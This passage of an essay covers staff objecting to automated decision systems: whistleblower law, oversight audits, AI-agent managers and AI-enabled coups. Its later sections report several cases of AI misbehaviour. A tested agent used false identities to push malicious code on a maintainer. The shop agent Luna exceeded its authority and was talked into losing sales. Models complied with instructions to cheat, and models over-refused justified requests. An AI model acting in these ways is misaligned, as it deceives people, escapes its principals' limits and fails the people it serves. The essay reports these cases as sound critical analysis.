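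There are good reasons for the rule. The people in Boyle's photographs and recordings hadn't agreed to take part, and if suspicion alone gave immunity, any employee could copy thousands of tax records and later say she was preparing a complaint. But a complaint without evidence is easy to dismiss, as when officials gave the Ombudsman a false explanation during its Robodebt investigation. So the rule works only if investigators collect the evidence themselves.

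Boyle pleaded guilty in May 2025 to four charges. Karmactive's *Boyle Whistleblower Case* lists them as disclosing protected information, making a record of it, recording a private conversation with a listening device, and recording another person's tax file number. On 28 August 2025 Kudelka recorded no conviction and put him on a $500 good behaviour bond for 12 months. *ATO whistleblower Richard Boyle given 12-month good behaviour bond* (Partis, 2025) reports that she found "extenuating circumstances" and accepted that his poor mental health was directly linked to the offences.

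His allegations had by then led to reforms at the tax office, according to InDaily's *Tears as ATO whistleblower walks free* (2025). Several independent inquiries had confirmed them, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Boyle appeal loss demonstrates urgent need for whistleblower protection reform* (2024). The centre, a campaign group that took part in his appeal, argues that prosecuting him discourages others from speaking up. His light sentence may not reassure them much, since he spent more than six years facing charges and said in 2024 that the experience had left him broken.

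The EU's rule on obtaining information might not have protected Boyle either, because secretly recording a conversation can be a crime in its own right. The European Court of Human Rights is more flexible. It counted Halet's theft of data against him but still found that the public interest in his disclosure outweighed it.

Staff who find a fault can usually reduce the risk by recording where the evidence is instead of copying it. An officer can note when an instruction was sent, who sent it and which system holds it, then ask a regulator to demand the original. She should take legal advice even on her notes, because one of the charges Boyle admitted was for writing down a number.

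### Systems that are harmful but lawful

A disclosure about an automated system often concerns harm that no law clearly forbids. For example, a fraud score might hold up 3,000 honest people's benefits for two months while officers check them, and every check might be lawful. Whistleblower protection laws differ widely in how they treat such cases.

| Law | Does it cover a harmful but lawful system? | Does it protect a disclosure to the press? |
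|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if the practice defeats the purpose of a relevant EU rule | Usually only after a regulator fails to act, or in an urgent case |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Yes, but with less weight than illegality | Yes, if no other channel would be effective |
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | If it involves gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a serious danger to health or safety | Yes, unless a statute or secrecy order forbids it |
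| California's SB 53 | Only if a frontier model poses a catastrophic risk | No |
| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act | If it endangers someone's health or safety | On stricter conditions |
| Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act | If it is unreasonable, unjust or oppressive | Usually only after an inadequate internal investigation |

Most of these laws protect health workers better than benefits staff, because a faulty alert can injure a patient, while a delayed payment usually causes hardship that their lists leave out. Australia's law covers the most subjects of the national laws, but it didn't protect Boyle from prosecution, because the problem was how he had gathered his evidence.

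The American and Australian laws both exclude mere disagreement with lawful policy. Legislators have reasons for this. If staff could publish confidential documents about any policy they thought harmful, a caseworker who thought benefits were too generous could do so as freely as one who thought them too low. But regulators often write rules for software only after it has done harm. A naviHealth case manager who disclosed the company's length-of-stay target in 2022 would have found it harder to name a rule the target broke than one who disclosed it after the federal rules changed in January 2024.

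Staff can sometimes fill this gap in protection by finding an older law that applies. The officer with 3,000 delayed claims could ask whether the agency has a legal duty to decide claims promptly, whether the score uses inaccurate personal data, and whether it delays one ethnic group more than another. If the answer to any is probably yes, she can report a suspected breach. If she can't find a breach, the European Convention may be her best protection, and most American employees in her position would have no protection.

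### Trade secrets, personal data and classified material

Companies that sell scoring systems often claim that the systems' workings are trade secrets. The EU's whistleblower directive gives a whistleblower a defence against trade secret claims if she meets its conditions and reasonably believes that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach, and she can't sign this protection away in her contract. American law is narrower. A 2016 federal statute gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law, but the immunity doesn't cover disclosures to a newspaper.

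The directive also protects staff against claims that they broke data protection rules, again only as far as the disclosure was necessary. An officer could probably show a regulator the 20 files she checked, but not a database of 50,000 claimants. American health privacy rules let staff give patients' records to a health oversight agency or to their own lawyer if they believe in good faith that the hospital is breaking the law or endangering patients. The rules don't let them give identifiable records to a reporter.

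Staff who disclose classified material get the least protection. The directive leaves national secrecy laws untouched. In Britain the Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public interest defence, and the whistleblowing law doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. American federal employees can take classified concerns to an inspector general, and members of the armed forces can also go to a member of Congress. The sources for the Lavender investigation described their targeting system to a magazine. If an American officer did the same with classified details, the whistleblower laws wouldn't protect the officer from prosecution, however serious the wrongdoing.

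## How can an institution make objection work?

Whistleblower laws mostly help staff after their institution has ignored them. An institution that acts on objections early can spare staff from having to go to a regulator or a reporter. Many institutions begin by requiring a person to review the system's outputs, but this review alone corrects surprisingly few errors.

### Human oversight on paper

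Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, and an agency can satisfy such a rule by having someone approve each output without reading it. Another 14 emphasize staff discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term. All of them rely on people being able to tell when an output is wrong. Most of the research Green reviewed found that people tend to overrule software in the wrong cases.

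Green also thinks these rules do harm, because they reassure the public about systems that aren't fit to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that courts have no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, a warning doesn't remove its flaws.

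Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief called the investigation sloppy, and the companies behind the software blamed its operators. The detectives did investigate badly, but they hadn't chosen the software, which the chief himself has admitted is wrong 96% of the time.

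Green proposes that an agency justify a system before using it. The agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and that staff can oversee it. It would test that oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on new surveillance technology.

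A review like this might have stopped Robodebt, but only if officials had described the scheme honestly. They left income averaging out of the proposal they sent to Cabinet. Such a review also comes too late for a nurse whose hospital already uses a sepsis alert. Green's evidence mostly concerns people who second-guess predictions, and he acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County caught many errors. His argument is strongest against an agency that relies on human review without having tested it.

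### Evidence since Green's survey

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran such a test with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Some had no help, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people which kind of AI they had and warned those with the AI that favoured men that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

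The warning made no difference. In Gaudeul and colleagues' conference summary, people followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased. Guessing would have matched the advice about half the time, so they were hardly following it blindly. But the professionals gave the discriminatory advice as much weight as the fair advice. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, since Germans still preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians.

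The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who put the company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their request is reasonable. An employer who tells staff to "use their judgement" hasn't told them whether they will get into trouble for a fair decision that costs the company money.

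Other experiments had similar results. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which people who saw biased recommendations chose interview candidates in ways that reflected the bias. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers report that people in their experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

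These are still artificial tasks. As *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces. One of the better real cases comes from Polish job centres, which from 2014 used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups. People in the lowest group, about 30% of the total, could expect little help. Clerks could reject the result but did so in just under one case in 100, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

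The clerks went along with the system mostly because they lacked time to consider each case, and also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Trust is an unlikely explanation, since in an official evaluation 44% of job centres called the system useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied the same system in *How Context Matters* and found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all shaped how staff oversaw it. An employer can change most of these, whereas automation bias often persists after training.

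### Forty-five seconds a case

Time is the simplest constraint to calculate. Suppose an agency gives one reviewer 600 cases in a 7.5-hour day. She has 45 seconds for each case if she never takes a break. If a proper check takes six minutes, 600 cases take 60 hours, and the agency needs eight reviewers.

The agency may not have budgeted for eight reviewers. Suppose caseworkers used to spend 15 minutes on each case, so that 600 cases kept 20 people busy. With eight reviewers the software saves 12 posts, and with one it saves 19. The agency saves the extra seven posts only because nobody has time to check the outputs. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, describes the general problem that agencies adopt these tools to free up staff time, but real oversight uses up the time saved.

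An agency with one reviewer could instead give her only the 75 cases she can check properly. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. A common approach is to send them the cases in which the system is least confident, but this can miss errors the system makes with high confidence. Robodebt's averaging had no way to signal that a debt was doubtful.

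A better rule might send her the 60 decisions each day that could do the most harm, such as stopping someone's income, plus 15 drawn at random from the rest. Over time, the random cases would show how often the unreviewed decisions are wrong. If more than 60 decisions a day could cause serious harm, the agency should hire more reviewers or automate fewer of those decisions.

### The authority to stop

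Car makers solved a similar problem by letting workers interrupt the process. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a plant in Fremont, California, that had been notorious for bad cars and absent workers. They rehired many of the same people, and quality soon approached that of Toyota's Japanese factories. The cord was only one of many changes, so the improvement can't be credited to it alone. Other General Motors plants copied the cord with less success, partly because managers still wanted the line to keep moving.

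Airline pilots have a similar power. Either pilot can usually call for a go-around, abandoning an unstable approach to try the landing again, and many airlines promise not to punish crews for it. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, a research and advocacy group, found that crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Permission to stop isn't enough when stopping means a delay and continuing usually causes no harm.

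An automated decision system needs a narrower kind of stop, because other people depend on it. If one officer could shut down a benefits system, thousands of honest claimants might wait for their money, and a hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts would lose the correct ones along with the false ones. An officer should be able to hold the harmful action in a single case, such as a debt notice, while everything else continues. Several holds for the same reason, perhaps five in a week, should oblige a manager to examine every case of that type. Each hold should last until somebody has reviewed the officer's reason, because if it expired after a few days, managers could defeat it by doing nothing.

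Aloisi and De Stefano want the remedies in the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to include a duty on employers to suspend harmful systems. That duty would protect staff who are managed by a system, and it would set a useful precedent for officers who use one in dealing with the public.

### Recording agreement as well as disagreement

Staff won't use a power to override a system if using it counts against them. NaviHealth's length-of-stay target openly penalised overrides, but an employer can discourage them without a target. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called IPIC that recommends people for immigration action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than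 an acceptance.

The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. Even without targets, having to type an explanation discourages rejections. An official who has 45 seconds per case and needs four minutes to explain a rejection uses up the time for five other cases.

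The Home Office could remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason either way. The officer might pick a reason from a list, such as "the record is wrong" or "the system lacked a fact", and add a sentence. Reasons for agreeing will soon become boilerplate if officers have to write hundreds a day, so an agency could ask for them in one in 20 accepted cases, chosen at random after the officer has decided. It could also ask officers for a provisional decision before they see the output. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's decisions, but it takes more time, and officers are already short of it.

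Logs are useful only if someone checks the cases behind them, including those where nobody objected. The earlier example of a reviewer who checked 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, shows why.

| | System was right | System was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted the output | 855 | 20 |
| Reviewer overrode the output | 95 | 30 |

If managers audit only the reviewer's 125 overrides, they'll find that 76% were mistaken and may decide to forbid overrides altogether. They won't see that 20 people suffered from errors she missed. To find those errors, they have to take a large enough sample of the 875 outputs she accepted. With 100 files they would have about a 9% chance of finding no errors, and with 300 they could expect to find about seven. The auditors should also decide each case before they see the system's output and the reviewer's decision, or they may defer to them.

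The institution has a legitimate interest in these audits, because an override can hide bias or error. Suppose an officer lifts fraud flags from 30 of 100 claimants in one ethnic group and 10 of 100 in another. She may be favouring the first group, or the system may be wrongly flagging it more often. If documents justify nearly all of her overrides, and the flags she left in place on the second group were also sound, the system is at fault. If half of her overrides for the first group have no supporting evidence, the agency should retrain her and, if that doesn't help, remove her authority to override.

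*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high rate of correction doesn't prove that oversight is good, and that few objections may only mean that people don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. Rates can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits, so an audit from the first few months may describe behavior that has since changed.

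Institutions should share audit results with the people who made the decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's research service, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An officer who learns that most of her hunches were wrong can stop acting on them. But if her manager uses the same figures to rank the team by how often they disagree with the software, she will probably stop overriding it, even when she has a document that proves it wrong.

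### Escalation and incident reports

Some objections will concern the manager who would normally hear them. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, sees this weakness in California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which employers must follow from January 2027. An employer may offer workers an appeal instead of the right to opt out of the system, but the person who hears the appeal can work in the hierarchy that installed the system. The rules don't say when the reviewer has to reverse a decision, and nobody has to publish the results of appeals.

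Staff who apply a system to other people need a better route than this. The person who hears their objection shouldn't answer to whoever owns the savings target, and should be able to demand documents and pause a decision. This could be a patient safety officer who reports to the board in a hospital, or a lawyer outside the division that runs the system in a benefits agency. Either should reply in writing by a fixed date, so that the objector knows when she has reason to go further.

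Reports of faults also need to reach people who can spot a pattern. On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA jet nearing Washington misunderstood an approach clearance and hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

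The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots trust NASA more than the regulator, which can take away their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, though the regulator can still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots who have committed another violation in the past five years.

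A hospital or benefits agency could adopt most of this. A nurse who followed a bad alert or overrode a good one could report it without fear of discipline, while one who had falsified a chart would get no protection. The limits matter because the institution still has to deal with careless or dishonest staff. The reports would be a poor measure of how often the system fails, since people choose what to report. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because staff didn't think the event needed reporting. An incident form should therefore state that a wrong output counts even if someone caught it in time.

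### Bargaining over the system

Staff can also negotiate these protections together. About 15,000 nurses went on strike in New York City in January 2026, and their demands included limits on hospitals' use of AI. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* reported that members of the California Nurses Association picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI in September. A week earlier, the legislature had passed the clinical-judgement bill that the union sponsored. Under the union's contract at UC Davis, nurses got to discuss the BioButton monitor in advance, but the hospital kept the final decision.

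American unions can't be sure of getting even that. The Roosevelt Institute notes that federal labour law doesn't clearly require employers to bargain over algorithmic management. But employers do have to bargain over discipline, so a union that can't negotiate the choice of a sepsis model could still ask for a clause protecting nurses from discipline for overrides they document and can support with a fact about the patient.

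German employees have more power because in most private companies they can elect a works council. An employer can't introduce technology capable of monitoring staff without the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. When the council has to assess an AI system, the employer must pay for an expert to advise the council. Deutsche Telekom and its works council have negotiated a series of agreements on digital technology since 2016, as well as a manifesto on AI. These rights concern the monitoring of staff, so they might not cover a tool that only scored patients, but they would cover one that also timed how quickly nurses answered its alerts.

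In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, a 2025 study for the OECD, Milanez tested what consultation can achieve. Workers at three German manufacturers used a simulated management system in a laboratory experiment, and the researchers altered the system in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed the design and agreed on versions that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. The participants were judging a simulation, and their firms already had works councils. Milanez calls for larger studies in other industries and countries.

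BT, the British telecommunications company, asked its field engineers and others to help design an algorithm that assigns repair jobs. According to Adams-Prassl in *Regulating AI at Work*, the company got the savings it hoped for, and the engineers kept some say over their schedules and could still respond to unforeseen events. Timing probably matters a good deal. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and by then the employer has usually signed the contract with the supplier.

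Unions and works councils represent staff, whose interests sometimes differ from those of patients and claimants. A union might reasonably want fewer alerts because they exhaust nurses, while patients would accept some exhaustion among nurses if it meant catching one more infection early. An institution that consults only its staff can therefore end up with a system that is pleasant to use but makes wrong decisions about claimants.

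### What one person can do

Many staff will work for institutions that have none of these arrangements. Suppose software tells a caseworker to suspend a man's housing benefit because he has an undeclared second job.

She should first check the facts, including those that support the software. The payroll record turns out to belong to a man with the same name but a different date of birth. She should also ask the claimant whether he has a second job that the record doesn't show.

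She then records her findings in the official file, including the date, the output and where each date of birth appears. If she has the authority to override the suspension, she should do so and log the wrong match as her reason. That may resolve this claimant's case, but the software will keep matching people by name.

If she lacks the authority, or her manager reverses the override, she should object in writing to someone who can change the decision. Half a page is enough if it gives the two dates of birth, the day the payment will stop and what she wants that person to do. If she objects only to "the algorithm", a manager can reply that it performs well in general without addressing the dates of birth.

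Next she should ask colleagues whether they have seen similar matches, without passing claimants' files around. They may tell her about a check she didn't know existed. If three of them have found the same fault, they can object together. A joint objection is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance and may give them legal protection as a group. Unions can do this on a larger scale. The Roosevelt Institute suggests they pool the explanations workers obtain under California's privacy rules, because thousands of decisions may show a pattern that no single explanation would reveal.

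An employee should get advice from a union or a lawyer before copying documents or speaking to anyone outside the agency. Richard Boyle's case shows that someone with a justified complaint can still be charged over how they gathered the evidence, and employees may have only a few weeks to challenge retaliation.

If the agency still does nothing, she can go to a regulator, most obviously the data protection authority, because the fault is inaccurate personal data. Adams-Prassl proposes that employers' notices about management software list the outside bodies a worker can turn to, including labour and equality regulators. Few employers do so now, so she may have to find the right body herself. She should send the regulator the count of mismatches, an explanation of how she and her colleagues chose the files, and the agency's replies to their objections.

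This order works if she has time. If the man's rent is due tomorrow, she should ask for a hold on the suspension and tell him how to appeal the same day, then go to her colleagues.

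## What changes when an AI agent gives the orders?

The software that matched payroll records by name could only recommend suspending a man's housing benefit. An AI agent can do far more. It is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools such as email, a web browser and a payment card. A few companies have begun to let agents hire people and tell them what to do, so far mostly as experiments.

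### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026 the research company Andon Labs opened Andon Market, an experimental shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants, some of whom got an offer after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company also has a café in Stockholm where, according to Fortune (2026), an agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made job offers.

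Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* relays a New York Times interview with Kaia Rivera, who does ordinary shop work for an AI manager, Luna. She unlocks the shop each morning, stocks the shelves and watches for shoplifters. Luna sends instructions over Slack, sometimes late at night or at weekends. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and it posted one employee's salary in a public channel. Rivera called it her most lenient boss ever, but said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Luna's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog, lists changes to staff schedules among the decisions that no person approved beforehand.

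Luna was stricter at least once. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that an employee working alone sent a message about leaving briefly. Luna's reply began with "STOP" and told the employee to come back at once, whatever the reason. Most managers would object to leaving an open shop unattended, but that order can't cover a medical emergency, and California law entitles most employees to a meal break during a long shift. An employee who was ill or owed a break would have been right to go.

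The same employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and later became known as the first person fired by an AI. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it and excused each late arrival. Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the staff handbook. Luna found the handbook and proposed a verbal warning, because it had no record of an earlier formal step. After Andon Labs told it that formal conversations had already taken place, Luna recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation, made the final decision and carried out the dismissal. Reports differ on whether Luna had issued earlier warnings itself.

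Most of this is Andon Labs' own account of its shop, and the staff know that researchers read the messages. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026). A workplace might be much less relaxed if the employer used agents to cut its wage bill.

### Directives that nobody authorised

A hospital that adopts a sepsis alert knows the range of instructions a nurse can receive from it. An alert may be wrong about a patient, but it will always concern sepsis. An AI agent can write any instruction, so an employer can't approve every one in advance. This weakens the argument that an automated directive is simply the employer's order delivered by software. The employer authorised the agent only for certain purposes, and its instructions may go beyond them.

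The clearest example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In August 2026, its *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had used false identities to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Although the institute had switched off some safety filters and allowed internet access, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and no human had wanted the maintainer to receive the request. The institute can't say how likely such behavior is outside testing.

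An outsider may also be behind an agent's order. In an earlier experiment that Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, employees talked a shopkeeping agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Someone could also persuade a shop's agent to tell a worker to hand over stock. Agents can also make promises beyond their authority. When an employee forgot her credit card and asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money through Venmo, a payment app on which it had no account.

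Staff owe obedience to their employer, not to its software. If an agent's directive falls outside what the employer has allowed it to decide, staff need not follow it, just as they need not take orders from a supplier. They should follow a directive within those limits even if it is foolish. Andon Labs let its AI agent, Luna, choose what to stock, and Luna bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on sale. A worker told to shelve them should do so, though she might mention that customers are unlikely to want them. She could ignore an order to buy more on her own credit card.

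An employer shouldn't be able to disown wrongdoing by calling it unauthorised, because the employer may have set a goal that invited it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the 13 experiments on dishonesty that Rahwan summarised. In some of them, people could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. When they handed the reporting to a machine and could set it a general goal, such as making more money, fewer than a fifth stayed honest. The general goal let them benefit from a lie without asking for one. If a shop tells its agent to maximise profit and the agent tells staff to mislead customers, the shop should answer for that order even though no person there gave it.

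A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay the passenger. The same principle ought to protect staff who rely on an agent in good faith. If an employer's agent approves an employee's day off, the employer shouldn't discipline her for taking it, even if the agent had no authority to approve it.

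### What staff may check

Staff can't verify everything. If an agent sends a worker 40 messages a day and it takes ten minutes to confirm each one with a person, confirming them all would take 400 minutes, or most of her shift. If mistakes in only two of them would have serious consequences, confirming those two would take 20 minutes.

She may reasonably ask for confirmation before she spends unusual sums, passes on personal information, ends someone's job or benefit, or does anything dangerous or hard to reverse. The confirmation should come from a named person through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as a phone number she already has. Luna has email, a phone line and access to Slack, so a message through any of these that "the manager has approved this" proves very little. She can also ask her employer who is responsible for the agent and what it may decide. If nobody can tell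 her, she is entitled to delay acting on any directive with serious consequences until somebody takes responsibility for it.

Staff can sometimes follow an agent's order before confirming it. If an agent reports a gas leak and tells everyone to leave, staff should leave, because an unnecessary evacuation does hardly any harm.

An AI agent can cause as much trouble by leaving staff without authority as by exceeding its own. According to The Next Web, two visitors tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty couldn't take the money because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. A person who can confirm a directive should therefore also be able to give one when the agent is unavailable.

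Checking what a directive asks for is often more useful than knowing who sent it. The maintainer could reject the code because it was malicious, whoever was behind the accounts. If a benefits officer gets a convincing message from a supposed colleague telling her to approve a debt, she can check the payslips before she worries about whether the colleague exists. Her check can also fail. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that, after the institute's report, security specialists warned about approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. Where a mistake would be very serious, two people should have to agree.

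If a directive turns out to be unauthorised, the worker should ignore it and report it, because the agent may have sent the same instruction to someone who will follow it.

### Human cooperation as a check on power

People managed by an AI agent can still refuse its orders, but if agents replace them, nobody is left to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument about governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom might refuse or warn others. Advanced AI could do their work. They argue that the danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has given them a hidden loyalty, or if a small group has exclusive access to the most capable ones.

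*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process that nobody has to plan. States and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and administer. As AI takes over these roles, leaders lose some of their reasons to listen to people. Each replacement may look sensible and save money. Michigan's unemployment agency did something similar on a small scale when it cut the staff most likely to hear from wrongly accused claimants.

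One objection is that human staff have usually obeyed. Most naviHealth case managers seem to have complied with its targets, and Robodebt ran for four years with staff sending out the debts. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers followed a scientist's instructions to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in the Polish village of Józefów offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to shoot Jewish civilians. About a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that 10–20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of it, but the battalion still murdered about 1,500 people that day.

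This reply shows that the check is weak, but a weak check can matter if a plan needs many people. If a plan needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, all 20 comply only about 12% of the time. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, with the same 10% chance of refusing, and all behave alike, the figure is 90%. This comparison overstates the human check, because plotters choose loyal officials and replace those who refuse, as the Józefów commander could. But refusal can also spread. In one of Milgram's experiments, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 participants went on to the end. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, which helped end the Soviet coup within three days.

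A model could in principle refuse more reliably than people. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to help with coups, and want auditors to look for hidden loyalties. But whoever controls the training can also remove the refusals. Experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models of 2024 and early 2025 were a poor substitute for reluctant staff. When a person told an agent to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in roughly 25–40% of cases and language models in roughly 60–95%. A specific ban on cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it, and a manager who wanted to cheat wouldn't add one. The experiments used online games with small sums, so we can't infer from them how soldiers or newer models would behave. The results still support keeping people in posts where their cooperation is needed, provided they can refuse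 without losing their jobs.

### When staff ask an AI for help

Staff who want to resist a directive may turn to a language model for advice. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how models respond to people who want to get round a rule. It used 1,290 invented requests, of which 119 concerned workplace rules and 130 rules applied by algorithmic systems, such as online platforms. Some requests involved fair rules, for comparison. In the others, the rule was unjust, unfairly applied or imposed without authority, or the person had a good reason to break it.

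Eighteen versions of models from seven families declined 75.4% of requests for help breaking a rule when breaking it was justified. This was partly because many requests involved information that could be dangerous in other hands, but the models still declined 59.6% of those that didn't. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed but still didn't help. Grok 4 helped most often, in 58% of the justified cases, but it also helped people evade fair rules a third of the time.

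This result is uncomfortable alongside those on cheating, because a model that carries out a manager's dishonest instruction and won't help an employee escape an unjust one favours whoever writes the rules. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and newer models have since appeared.

The finding is also less discouraging for staff than it sounds, because the paper counted a response as a refusal even if it offered sympathy or pointed to a legal route, as long as it did not help the person break the rule. An officer who asks how to alter a claimant's file to remove a false debt will often be better off with the legal route. But refusing to help a clerk who needs to keep a woman's address from her violent former partner for a day could do real harm.

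Pattison and colleagues deliberately excluded requests for help with complaints, so their results don't show that models refuse those. A caseworker will probably get further by asking for help with a written objection than by asking how to get round the system. She should leave out the claimant's name, and use her employer's assistant only if she is willing for her manager to read the conversation.
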